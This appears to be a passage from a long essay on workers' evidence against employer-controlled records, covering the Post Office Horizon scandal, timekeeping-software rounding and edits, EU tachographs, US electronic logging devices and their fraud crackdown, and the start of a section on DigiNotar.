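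These objections have some merit against a duty to announce every tool, so Newsom's veto was defensible. A hospital shouldn't need a legal notice for each program that helps fill a rota. The objections are much weaker against a ban on automated termination, because dismissals are far rarer than shift assignments and mistaken ones do far more harm. At two hours per case, reviewing the roughly 300 Baltimore dismissals would have taken about 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person.

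Reviewing the warnings takes more time than reviewing the dismissals. At two to six warnings per dismissal under Amazon's rule, 600 to 1,800 warnings led to those 300 dismissals, and other workers received warnings without losing their jobs. SB 947 covers both discipline and termination, whereas the Oxford ban covers only termination. An employer could reasonably want to spend less time on each warning, but it can't skip them all and rely on a careful review before dismissal, because by then nobody may remember that the conveyor stopped.

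Employers could also object that human review leaves room for favouritism. A ban on automated termination does not reduce that risk, so employers would still need to record each override and the reason for it.

The right to accurate decisions would probably do more for the packer than the ban. Her employer could try to satisfy a ban by pointing to the manager's click and claiming that the manager had thought about the case. But someone would have to check the maintenance tickets to answer a worker who says the conveyor stopped for 45 minutes every shift.

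## Post Office Horizon and records the supplier could change

In the packer's case, a reviewer could find the conveyor fault because a maintenance team kept its own tickets. The people who ran Britain's post offices often had much less evidence to help them. From about 2000, the state-owned Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a computer system that the technology company Fujitsu ran under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the branch manager responsible. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that more than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions between 1999 and 2015.

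Alan Bates and hundreds of other subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, sued the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) ruled on whether Horizon was reliable. It made no findings on individual claims, so it is evidence of what Horizon could do to a branch's account but doesn't establish what caused each shortfall.

### How an account could show missing cash

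Horizon was both a till and a ledger. When a clerk sold stamps or took payment for a gas bill, Horizon worked out the price and recorded the sale. It also kept totals of the branch's cash and stock. Accounts ran in trading periods of four or five weeks. At the start of each period, the physical cash and stock were supposed to match Horizon's totals. Horizon then recorded every sale, payment and delivery, and used these records to calculate what the branch should hold at the end.

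Suppose, with invented numbers, that a branch starts with £20,000 in cash, receives a delivery of £5,000, takes £30,000 from customers and pays out £28,000. It should hold £27,000. If a software fault records the delivery twice, Horizon's total will be £32,000. The subpostmaster counts £27,000 and appears to have lost £5,000, although no money is missing. If Horizon had worked properly and a clerk had stolen £5,000, the shortfall would be the same. Recounting the cash would not show which had happened, but checking the delivery slip might.

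A subpostmaster named Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, had a similar problem when he moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and the money "disappeared" from Horizon. A Post Office witness said this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps. Fraser believed Latif, whose experience closely resembled a known fault. The Post Office's account of the correct procedure, like Uber's rule that two employees must agree, was not evidence of what had happened.

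By the end of the trial, even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Fraser found many more. He concluded that the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of its online successor was questionable. Until 2017, there was a material risk that Horizon had caused a shortfall. The experts agreed that the version introduced that year was much better, but this was partly because the Post Office had found bugs in live use and fixed them, so it could not use the improved version to defend the earlier ones.

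The Post Office's lawyers suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. Fraser disagreed, but no one could calculate how often bugs caused losses, because Fujitsu had not kept full records of the faults subpostmasters reported and what it found when it investigated them.

Even a low overall error rate would not have settled whether a disputed account was correct. A system that handles a billion transactions a year and gets one in a million wrong makes 1,000 errors a year. Accounts with no discrepancy rarely lead to a dispute, so errors will be far more common among disputed accounts than among accounts in general.

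### From a discrepancy to a prosecution

Banks, energy companies and the lottery operator Camelot kept their own records of the business that branches did for them, and largely automated checks compared those records with Horizon's. A mismatch shows only that one of the two records is wrong, and someone has to find out which. The experts agreed that errors in outside companies' data had also caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

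When the records differed, the Post Office could issue a transaction correction, which adjusted the branch's account. It issued more than 100,000 a year for much of the period in dispute. Lottery sales produced many of them because Camelot's terminals had no electronic link to Horizon. Lottery corrections came to about £22.8 million in 2007 and £4.5 million in 2011, and fell below £1 million in 2012, when the Post Office introduced an automatic feed. Fraser treated the feed as a repair to an inadequate system, whereas the Post Office had tended to blame careless subpostmasters. He was probably right about the feed's purpose, but it can't be the only cause of the fall, most of which came before 2012.

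Subpostmasters could cover a shortfall with their own money or "settle centrally", which moved the debt to an account with the Post Office. The Post Office also suspended subpostmasters, ended their contracts and prosecuted them. In the Bates litigation, its counterclaims included damages for fraud.

Most subpostmasters were contractors, so losing a branch was legally different from being dismissed. But the Post Office also employed people to do similar work in branches it managed directly, and it installed Horizon in all its branches, as Fraser explained in an earlier ruling, *Judgment No.2 for case of Alan Bates & Others v Post Office*. The type of contract affects what a person can claim, but not whether the software added up the money correctly. An employer that dismisses a cashier over a till shortage needs the same evidence the Post Office needed to end a subpostmaster's contract.

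### What Fujitsu staff could change

Some Fujitsu staff could alter branch data remotely. A supplier may have good reason to do this, for example to repair an account after a terminal fails halfway through a transaction. A ban on all remote access would leave such errors in place. But a repair can also introduce a new error, and the subpostmaster would be responsible for the resulting balance.

The questions that both sides agreed to put to the court covered several kinds of change, including inserting, editing or deleting transactions, rebuilding a branch's data, and installing fixes that could affect accounts. Each would leave different evidence. An investigator can identify an inserted transaction if the system records where it came from. An edit destroys the old figure unless the system keeps it, and a deletion may leave only a gap in a numbered sequence. A fix could unintentionally change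 the accounts of many branches.

Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of its powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office. The truth emerged through evidence from Richard Roll, who had worked at Fujitsu in Horizon's early years. By then, the Post Office had made public statements that turned out to be misleading. The judge attributed this to Fujitsu's secrecy and did not decide who at the Post Office had known what, or when.

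The Post Office itself may not have known what Fujitsu's staff could do, so a subpostmaster had very little chance of finding out. She might reasonably assume that only people in her branch could change its account. If she then saw an entry she didn't recognise, she would suspect her own assistant before an engineer at Fujitsu.

A full log of remote access could have cleared the engineer or the assistant. But Fraser found that Fujitsu lacked records of how its staff had used and controlled their "powerful access roles". This seems to have been corrected in about 2017, after most of the disputed shortfalls. Missing access logs don't prove that anyone altered a particular account, but they make it much harder for the supplier to rule this out.

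### The audit store and the reports used instead

Fujitsu also kept a separate audit store of what people did at the counter, including the keys they pressed. Nobody was supposed to be able to change or overwrite data once they were in the store. The Post Office's expert called the store a secure "gold standard" that could contain only events from the counter. Fraser accepted this description and called the audit data the best evidence of what had happened on Horizon.

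The store still depended on Fujitsu, which ran both the store and the system whose accuracy was in dispute. Checkpoints held by an outside party could have revealed later changes to the store, but not an entry that was already false when it reached the store, such as a delivery that an upstream fault had recorded twice.

The Post Office had to request audit data from Fujitsu. Each year's contract covered a certain number of requests, and Fujitsu charged for any more. The parties could not agree on the price, but the figures they discussed were hundreds of pounds per request. Some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged staff from asking. A subpostmaster who blamed Fujitsu's software for a shortfall therefore needed the Post Office, her opponent in the dispute, to request the evidence from Fujitsu and possibly pay for it.

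The Post Office argued that it couldn't reasonably "crack open" a sealed store for every transaction correction. This is fair on cost, since checking 100,000 corrections a year at £300 a request would come to £30 million, and many of them were routine. Fraser agreed that the Post Office did not need audit data for every correction. But he could see no good reason not to consult the data when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall, and even less reason when the Post Office was suspending, terminating or prosecuting someone. He also pointed out that reading the data would not break the seal, which was there to stop people changing the data.

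In many disputes, the Post Office relied instead on management reports, including those from a system called Credence. A 2011 review by the accountants Ernst & Young had found serious weaknesses in the controls on changes to Credence. Developers at Logica, an outside supplier, could put their own uncontrolled changes into the live system, including changes to data that the Post Office used as "audit evidence". Several users could also create and alter reports without a documented request, test or approval. Some did so through generic accounts, similar to the shared login for Amazon's cameras in France.

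Credence's timestamps also differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. An investigator who did not know this could match a shortfall to the wrong transaction, or to a clerk who had already gone home. The Post Office's witnesses disagreed about whether Credence recorded every keystroke in a branch, and Fraser found that it sometimes did not.

### A £76.09 bill at Lepton

A small dispute at the Lepton branch, near Huddersfield, shows how much the choice of record mattered. On 4 October 2012, a customer paid a British Telecom bill of £76.09 by withdrawing £80.00 from a Lloyds TSB account, and was due £3.91 in change. Horizon also recorded a reversal of the payment, as if someone had cancelled it and settled the £76.09 in cash.

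The Post Office sent the branch a transaction correction for £76.09, and the branch paid it. The subpostmaster denied reversing the payment. He thought his reputation was at stake, so he brought in a forensic accountant.

Credence indicated that the subpostmaster had made the reversal. When Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, consulted the audit data, he found that the subpostmaster had not made it. An internal report by Helen Rose and a Post Office witness under cross-examination both confirmed his finding.

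The table lists the records relevant to the dispute. The last two rows and some of the access described in the last column are inferred from how the transaction worked.

| Record | What it showed or could show | Who could consult it |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction correction | The Post Office wanted £76.09 from the branch | The subpostmaster and the Post Office |
| Credence data | The subpostmaster had reversed the payment | The Post Office |
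| Audit data | The subpostmaster had not reversed it | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
| Bank's and British Telecom's records | Whether £80.00 left the account and whether the bill was paid | The two companies and their customer |
| Count of the cash drawer | Whether £76.09 had left the branch in cash | The subpostmaster, if he counted it soon enough |

The subpostmaster could not settle the dispute with the records he had. A prompt count of the drawer might have shown that the cash was still there, but not who or what had made the reversal. Only the audit data could show that, and the Post Office could have requested them before it demanded the money.

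The times should also have prompted someone to check the original data. According to the passage of the Rose report that Fraser quotes, the payment was reversed at 10:37, five minutes before it was made at 10:42. This may be a copying error, or the two times may come from different clocks, although the known one-hour difference does not explain a gap of five minutes.

Few people would hire an accountant over £76.09, when paying is quicker and probably cheaper. A count of formal disputes would miss everyone who paid, so it would underestimate how often the system was wrong. The payment could also look like an admission, as could Sandra C.'s attendance at Shipt's course. The Rose report records that the branch "duly settled" the correction, and a later investigator who read only that might conclude the subpostmaster had accepted the blame.

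### Fujitsu's fault records

Fujitsu had other records that could have helped subpostmasters. Its staff wrote a report (PEAK) on each incident they investigated and kept a Known Error Log (KEL) of faults they had identified. In February 2006, Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote that one problem had been around for years and "affects a number of sites most weeks". The documents also show Fujitsu staff debating whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about faults.

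Some PEAKs recorded that visiting engineers, or the Post Office's own auditors, had watched a fault happen and ruled out user error. Fujitsu staff still blamed the user in the code they chose when closing some of these cases. A manager who counted the codes would have concluded that users were causing the problems, even though the text of the same reports contained evidence that they weren't. Fraser rejected a Fujitsu witness's analysis of the codes as wholly unreliable.

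The claimants struggled to get these documents. Earlier in the litigation, Fujitsu, through the Post Office, had played down the importance of the PEAKs and KELs, but the judge came to regard them as "a very good means of getting at the truth". Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 more KELs in September 2019, two months after the trial ended, so neither the experts nor the judge could take them into account.

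The Post Office also passed up chances to investigate. On 1 July 2016, its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blog post about a fault at the Dalmellington branch. She worried that the Post Office or its suppliers had been lax in handling £24,000. A senior colleague, Rob Houghton, asked for an urgent review, but later that day told staff to "stand down". The emails are heavily redacted, and no Post Office witness explained the change of mind.

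That month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its IT as "not fit for purpose". On 28 July, the Post Office's solicitors wrote to the claimants that its investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches. Although the strategy covered more than Horizon and was not a finding about any particular shortfall, Fraser considered the letter inconsistent with it.

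### The presumption that the computer was working

In a criminal trial, a defendant had to overcome a legal presumption as well as these gaps in the evidence. English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set a different rule. Prosecutors could use computer evidence only if they could show that the computer had been operating properly or that no improper use had affected it, according to a law firm's summary by Harris (2025). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, attributes the presumption that replaced this rule to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

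The presumption can be rebutted. According to the EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, if a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was. In principle, a subpostmaster only had to give the court a reason to think there might be a bug, without having to find it.

In practice, the best reasons to doubt Horizon's figures were in Fujitsu's PEAKs, KELs and audit data. A subpostmaster could testify that she had not taken the money, but a thief would say the same. She could ask for the error logs if she knew they existed, and the Post Office could reply that she had not identified a fault that made them relevant. The prosecution still had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but once the court accepted Horizon's figure as evidence that money was missing, the subpostmaster had to explain where it had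 gone.

There is a good argument for some presumption, because phone records, bank statements and till receipts all come from computers, and trials would take much longer if an expert had to vouch for every one. The old rule also would not necessarily have prevented a case like Horizon. A Fujitsu employee might have assured the court that the system was working, and that assurance would have been worth little unless someone checked it against the company's error logs.

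A better rule would make the presumption depend on disclosure. Before relying on it, a prosecutor would have to hand over records of the system's known errors, recent changes and remote access. These would probably be short and reveal little for most phone records, but for Horizon they would have given subpostmasters the evidence they needed to challenge the figures. Gaps in the remote access log would also have been informative.

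The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between 21 January and 15 April 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including through AI and algorithms, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. This distinction would be difficult to apply to the packer. The time of a single scan looks like something a device recorded, but software uses those scans to generate her weekly rate. A court that questioned the rate while presuming that the scans were correct could therefore miss the fault.

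The call for evidence did not itself change the law, and it concerned only criminal proceedings in England and Wales. An employer can put the same burden on a worker in a disciplinary hearing without a legal presumption, as Amazon could with its idle-time figures.

### Convictions, compensation and the inquiry

Courts quashed the first Horizon convictions in 2020, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation. Rowe reports more than 700 convictions and around 1,000 wrongful prosecutions, while The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* says around 1,000 people were both prosecuted and convicted. The figure of 1,000 evidently means different things in the two reports, so it is safer not to treat it as a count of convictions.

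Many more people lost money than were prosecuted. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87 per cent of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also announced an independent investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. One of these programs, Capture, already has its own compensation scheme.

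The public inquiry into Post Office Horizon, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has published only the first volume of its final report, which came out in July 2025 and covers the human impact and compensation. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of what happened to them, and that at least 59 others had contemplated suicide. Some people had been held liable for small sums and others wrongly imprisoned, according to the inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The Independent reports that he also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, and criticised the Post Office and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to compensation.

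The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together, but it must first give everyone Williams intends to criticise a chance to respond. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026), by a journalist who has long covered the case, reported that this process would last until at least the end of August 2026. The inquiry had not published the volumes by 30 November.

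The delay also affects the criminal investigation, because the police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges. By late November, they were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They had said earlier in the year that they would need 210 investigators to finish their files by late 2027 or early 2028, but they had only 135.

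## Working-time records in time clocks and vehicle recorders

The subpostmaster at Lepton could not see the data that cleared him. Many hourly workers have the same problem with their time records, because they clock in and out themselves but their employer controls the entries afterwards. Truck drivers are better protected because the European Union and the United States, to keep exhausted drivers off the road, require a recorder in the cab that the employer cannot freely edit.

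### Rounding, lunch deductions and edits

Tippett, Alexander and Eigen (2017), in *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance*, examined 13 programs that American employers use to record hours. They relied on the makers' websites and demonstration videos because buying all 13 programs would have been expensive and the terms of the free trials seemed to forbid research. A video can prove that a feature exists, but not how many employers turn it on. The authors say they have no figures on how often managers misuse these features.

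The simplest feature is rounding, which moves each clock time to the nearest multiple of a set interval. If the interval is a quarter of an hour, 8:53 and 9:07 both become 9:00. US law permits rounding as long as the gains and losses average out over time, but they may not, because employers also discipline people for lateness. A worker who would get a warning for clocking in at 9:05 learns to clock in at 8:55, and rounding removes five minutes from her recorded time every morning.

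Many programs also deduct a lunch break automatically. Federal law allows this if workers can report a missed lunch, but it requires employers to pay for rest breaks of 5 to 20 minutes. The Conversation's *Cheating workers out of wages is easier than ever* cites studies in which nurses could not take any break in about 10 per cent of shifts and had nobody to relieve them for meals and breaks in about 40 per cent.

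The third feature lets supervisors change the recorded times. They need to be able to do this because people forget to clock out, but some designs make it very easy. One program has a slider that supervisors drag to the "correct" time. Another can delete all of a worker's clock times and insert her scheduled hours instead. One user's video shows a menu of reasons for an edit that includes "unapproved - late punch". An American employer may discipline an hourly worker for working overtime without approval, but it still has to pay her for it.

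Tippett later studied 330 court cases and found the same three practices, according to Nextgov's *Digital Time-Tracking Systems Are Draining Worker Pay* (2018). Court cases are a poor guide to how common the practices are, but they confirm that employers use the features in the videos against workers.

### One week's pay

Suppose the packer from the earlier examples works in the United States for $20 an hour. She is scheduled to work 40 hours a week, from 9:00 to 17:30 each day with an unpaid half-hour lunch. She starts packing as soon as she clocks in. The software rounds her clock times to the quarter-hour and deducts 30 minutes for lunch every day. On Tuesday she works through lunch. On Thursday she stays late to finish an order, and her manager changes her recorded finishing time to 17:30.

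| Day | Clocked in and out | Minutes worked | Minutes paid | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8:53–17:36 | 493 | 480 | Rounding takes 13 |
| Tuesday | 8:55–17:34 | 519 | 480 | Rounding takes 9, the lunch deduction 30 |
| Wednesday | 8:54–17:37 | 493 | 480 | Rounding takes 13 |
| Thursday | 8:56–18:10 | 524 | 480 | Rounding adds 1, the manager's edit takes 45 |
| Friday | 8:57–17:32 | 485 | 480 | Rounding takes 5 |
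| Week | | 2,514 | 2,400 | 114 minutes |

All 114 minutes are overtime at $30 an hour, so she loses $57. The employer clearly owes her $37.50 of that, for Tuesday's lunch and Thursday evening. The other $19.50 depends on whether rounding evens out over a longer period. Rounding did help her slightly on Thursday, until the edit.

Her payslip shows 40 hours, as she would expect from her schedule. The edit history, if she could read it, would show Thursday's original time, the new one, the manager's name and perhaps a reason. It would show nothing for Tuesday, because nobody edited anything that day. The lunch deduction and the rounding account for 69 of the 114 minutes, but they are settings, so the edit history would not include them. To find those minutes, an investigator needs the raw clock times and the rules in force that week.

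Tippett and colleagues found that the programs kept the original entry even when the screen made it look as if the new one had replaced it. They think a supervisor who believes the old figure is gone may edit more boldly. An auditor or expert witness can use the history, usually long after the event, but the worker may not hear of the edit. In the usual process, the supervisor edits the time card, approves it and sends it straight to payroll.

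Some workers can lose more than the packer did. Tippett (2018), writing about a nurse at a Texas hospital, calculated that a worker could lose up to 44 minutes of pay a day, or $1,382 a year, to rounding and lunch deductions. The 44 minutes are presumably seven at each end of the shift plus a half-hour lunch. The dollar figure matches 260 days at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so a nurse on the same settings would lose a good deal more. That figure is a maximum, though, and few people would work through every lunch.

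### Sending the edit back to the worker

In some of the programs, however, the supervisor can approve or reject a time card, but only the worker can change it. With one of these programs, the packer's manager would have had to send the card back on Thursday and ask her to replace 18:10 with 17:30, and she could have refused.

These versions exist largely because of the US Defense Department, which advises contractors in its audit manual not to let supervisors edit time cards if they are also responsible for meeting a budget. The ordinary federal rules on time records date from the 1980s and were written for paper records. BigTime, one of the makers, charged an extra $5 per user per month for the version that met the defence rules, or $3,000 a year for a firm with 50 workers. Kronos, a much larger company, sold what one blogger called a "little-known" add-on that lets employees accept or reject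 their managers' changes.

Time-clock makers trust workers less than they trust managers. They advertise fingerprint readers that stop "buddy punching", where someone clocks in for an absent friend. Buddy punching is a real problem that employers are entitled to prevent, but a manager with a tight payroll budget also has a motive to falsify records, and can alter the hours of a whole team.

Sending edits back to workers for approval also benefits an honest employer. Under a 1946 Supreme Court ruling, if a court finds an employer's time records inaccurate, workers may prove their hours from memory. A history showing that the worker approved each change would be a strong defence. In Constangy's *Is your timekeeping system creating wage-hour liability?*, a lawyer who advises employers was not very concerned that supervisors can edit entries, but thought the software should display every edit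 with the original time and an explanation. The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make employers adopt these practices. In one case described in The Conversation, the company settled for $450,000 and would still have gained money overall from its rounding policy.

### The 2019 European ruling on working time

In Europe the dispute was about whether employers had to record daily hours at all. The Spanish union CCOO asked a court to declare that Deutsche Bank must set up a recording system that would show whether staff were working within the permitted hours. In May 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that member states must require employers to have such a system (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States must require employers to set up a system*, 2019).

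The system for recording working time must be "objective, reliable and accessible". The commentary *Do Employers Need to Record Working Time?* explains why. EU law limits working hours and guarantees rest. Without a record, nobody can reliably establish how long someone worked, when, or how much was overtime. Workers then find it excessively difficult to enforce their rights, and employers can't check that they are complying.

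The court let national governments decide the form of the system, and they may take account of the type and size of the business. It did not rule on who may edit an entry. Arguably, a record still fails the test if a manager can silently change 18:10 to 17:30, because it no longer measures the time worked. The requirement that records be "accessible" is more useful to the packer, because if she can open her own record on Friday, she can dispute Thursday's edit while the colleague who packed beside her still remembers the late order.

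### The tachograph and its four cards

Lorry drivers in the EU have had a far more specific system for decades. Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 requires most goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, and most buses, to carry a tachograph, which records driving time, speed and distance. A sensor on the gearbox sends pulses to a unit in the cab as the vehicle moves. The sensor and unit are paired and their communication is encrypted, and an approved workshop fits seals that break if someone removes the parts. The unit records driving when the lorry moves, and the driver selects other work, availability or rest when it stops.

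Everyone who uses the unit needs a smart card, and each type of card permits different things.

| Card | Who holds it | What the holder may read | What the holder may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The driver personally | Their own activities | The activity selected while stationary, and entries for time away from the vehicle |
| Company | The transport firm | Data recorded while the firm was operating the vehicle | Only the lock that keeps other firms from reading its data |
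| Workshop | An approved fitter | Data needed for tests and repairs | Calibration, such as the tyre size used to work out distance |
| Control | Police or inspectors | Everything in the unit and on the driver's card | No activity data |

The unit in the vehicle and a card the driver carries both store the driver's hours. The firm has to download both records regularly and keep the files for at least a year. Each download carries a digital signature from the card or the unit, so if a manager later shortens the driving time in the firm's copy, the signature will no longer match. The driver can ask the firm for copies, and a roadside inspector can read the card without going through the firm.

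A workshop could make every journey look shorter by entering a false tyre size. The law therefore requires approved workshops, a PIN for each workshop card, a record of each calibration and an inspection of the tachograph at least every two years.

Much of the record still depends on which activity the driver selects. The sensor can detect that the lorry has stopped, but not whether the driver is asleep or unloading. A driver who selects rest while unloading, perhaps because the firm expects it, creates a false entry with a valid signature.

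### Who may edit an American driver's log

The American equivalent is the electronic logging device (ELD). The requirements set by the trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The device connects to the engine and must record the date, time and position with no input from the driver or the company. It records driving once the truck exceeds a set speed of no more than 5 miles an hour. If the truck then stands still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to enter what she is doing, and if she doesn't respond within a minute, it records her as on duty but not driving.

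At the end of each day the driver checks the record, corrects it, certifies that it is true and submits it to the company. FMCSA (2022) has confirmed that the company may propose edits only after the driver has certified the record. The driver must accept or reject each proposal, and must certify the record again before an accepted change takes effect. The same applies to edits suggested by software, so software that classifies a stop as a lunch break can't alter the driver's log without her agreement.

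On Thursday, the packer's manager removed 45 minutes without asking her. Suppose a driver records the same amount of unloading as on-duty time, and her company proposes to change it to off duty. If she agrees, the new entry becomes active and the device keeps the old one, marked as changed. If she refuses, her entry stands and the device keeps the company's proposal, marked as rejected. Either way, an investigator can see who proposed the change.

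Driving time has extra protection because no one, including the driver, may shorten driving time that the device recorded automatically. The exceptions are for time logged to the wrong person. A driver can claim hours recorded while no one was logged in, and two drivers who share a truck can correct driving time logged to the wrong one of them if both confirm the change.

The company must keep a back-up of the records for six months on a separate device. Drivers can get their own records from the ELD without going through the company, and the company must not coerce a driver into certifying something false. That ban is hard to enforce, because a driver who expects worse loads if she refuses an edit may press "accept", and the log will not record any phone call in which the company pressured her. If she refuses to certify the log again, the company's proposed edit still stays in the record,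 according to official guidance reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Hours of Service*. The guidance also says that certification is partly meant to protect drivers from changes made without them.

The protection against tampering is weak. The device calculates a check value for each entry by adding up numbers that represent its characters and scrambling the total with a published formula. This catches some accidental errors. But addition ignores order, so changing 13:05 to 15:03 gives the same check value, and anyone who makes a bigger change can use the formula to calculate a new check value. The rule also refers to standards for signing and encrypting files sent to inspectors, which protect a file in transit but can't correct entries that were already false. Hash-based logs, which the next section explains, are much harder to alter unnoticed.

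### Falsified logs and how inspectors find them

All the American rules on editing rely on the device complying with them. On 12 November 2026 FMCSA removed 121 ELDs from its list of registered devices, and the makers of 12 more withdrew theirs. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* reports that, according to officials, carriers could phone a support line to have driving time erased and rest periods invented while the truck was on the road. Officials also said that some carriers uploaded false logs during roadside inspections, and that others had logs showing trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, because someone had recorded a long drive as taking fewer hours than it did.

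In the first of these schemes, the ELD supplier's staff rewrote the record, as Fujitsu's staff could rewrite a branch's accounts. The driver's right to reject an edit can't stop someone who can bypass the editing screen. It also can't prevent a false entry that the driver and company both want, as they may if both earn more from extra miles. Requiring consent protects the driver and company from each other, but an inspector is needed to protect other road users.

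Inspectors look for inconsistent records. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, wants software to flag file numbers out of sequence, impossible distances and altered driver details for people to examine, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*. The rule helps by requiring an ELD to number its entries consecutively and log the truck's position at least once an hour while it is moving. Fuel receipts, toll charges and delivery papers are better evidence because the device's supplier doesn't control them. A fuel receipt from Indiana, for example, can contradict a log that shows the driver resting in Ohio at the time.

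Tachograph fraud in Europe takes different forms because the hardware is harder to alter. Some drivers use another person's card after reaching their own limit. Others interfere with the sensor so that a moving lorry appears parked. Newer tachographs therefore compare the sensor's signal with a second source of motion data, such as satellite positions, and record any mismatch. Inspectors can read a few warning signs by radio from a passing lorry, but they must stop it and examine the tachograph before penalising anyone.

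### Removals and new checks on devices

American regulators had made fraud easier by letting manufacturers certify their own devices, which FMCSA then put on its list. The agency had not historically tested the devices or checked their software first, the consultant Brandon Wiseman wrote in a blog post quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking. *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that in 2024 the National Transportation Safety Board urged FMCSA in a crash report to tighten the requirements because companies and drivers were creating false logs.

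FMCSA removed 38 devices in 2025, over 80 per cent more than the year before, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). In December 2025 the agency announced a "complete overhaul" of vetting, in which it would check the maker's contact details and the device's technical specifications and photographs, and look for signs of fraud. It removed another 60 devices in 2026 before the November announcement. About 1,050 were registered in May, according to FreightWaves' *79 ELDs revoked since January. 12 more just hit the list* (2026), so the 121 removed in one day were equivalent to more than a tenth of that list.

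Removing one brand of ELD may not remove the fault. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) reports that many ELDs with different names run the same software, and that makers still did not have to submit their devices to independent testing. Trucking companies and drivers, who often disagree about regulation, both want stricter approval. The companies' association favours certification by independent bodies. According to Guthrie in *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association wants a federal process and says self-certification invites fraud. FMCSA was expected to propose new rules in November 2026.

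A device's removal from the approved list is also weak evidence about any single log. FMCSA gave no reasons for removing individual devices. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that the agency reinstated one of the 121 after six days, which the regulations allow if the maker corrects every deficiency, but did not explain what had been wrong or what the maker had done about it. Many honest drivers presumably used the others. If one of them is in a dispute over last summer's hours, her employer can now say that her records came from a device the government had removed from its list. She will need fuel receipts to support her hours, just as an inspector needs them to check a log. Her company has until 12 January 2027 to replace the device, and until it does, she is supposed to keep her hours on paper or in other logging software.

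### Surveillance and the driver's protection

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association challenged an earlier American rule on these recorders, and a federal appeals court struck it down in August 2011, according to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014). The court objected that FMCSA had not properly dealt with harassment. For example, a dispatcher who can see that a driver has two legal hours left may wake her up and tell her to use them. When FMCSA asked for comments on its current rules in 2022, it received more than a thousand, many from truckers who said the devices had not made the roads safer.

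The recorder also removes some useful discretion. A driver who reaches a full truck park at the end of her legal hours may have to drive another ten minutes to find a safe place to stop. She might have left those minutes out of a paper log, but the recorder keeps them, and she can only add an explanation.

The current rule limits what the ELD must collect. The device records position to within about a mile, and only when something changes or an hour has passed. On personal trips the company has authorized, it records position only to within about ten miles and leaves out the mileage. These limits are worth having, but they apply only to the log. A company can collect much more by installing a separate tracker or a camera pointed at the driver's face.

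Still, a driver has better evidence than most other workers. If a company sacks her for refusing a delivery, she can show that she had 20 minutes of driving time left and that the trip would have taken two hours. If it says she agreed to call her unloading a break, her log shows whether she did. The recorder is least helpful for time spent parked, because it relies on her to enter whether she was working or resting, and a company can pressure her before she does.

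On balance the bargain seems fair for heavy trucks, because location data catch a driver and company who agree to falsify hours and endanger other people on the road, which requiring the driver's consent can't do. A packer who stays late endangers nobody else, so there is no similar case for tracking her around the warehouse, and Amazon's scanners already record far more about its workers than payroll needs. She would have kept her $57 if the time clock had sent Thursday's edit to her phone, kept the 18:10 entry and let her refuse the change, and her employer would not have needed to collect anything new about her.

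## DigiNotar, Certificate Transparency and logs that reveal changes

An ELD supplier's staff could erase driving time because they controlled the system that stored the logs. In the summer of 2011, an intruder gained the same control over the records of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. A certificate authority signs digital certificates to vouch that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept certificates from any authority on their lists, so anyone who could make DigiNotar sign a certificate for Google could pose as Google to people whose internet traffic they intercepted.

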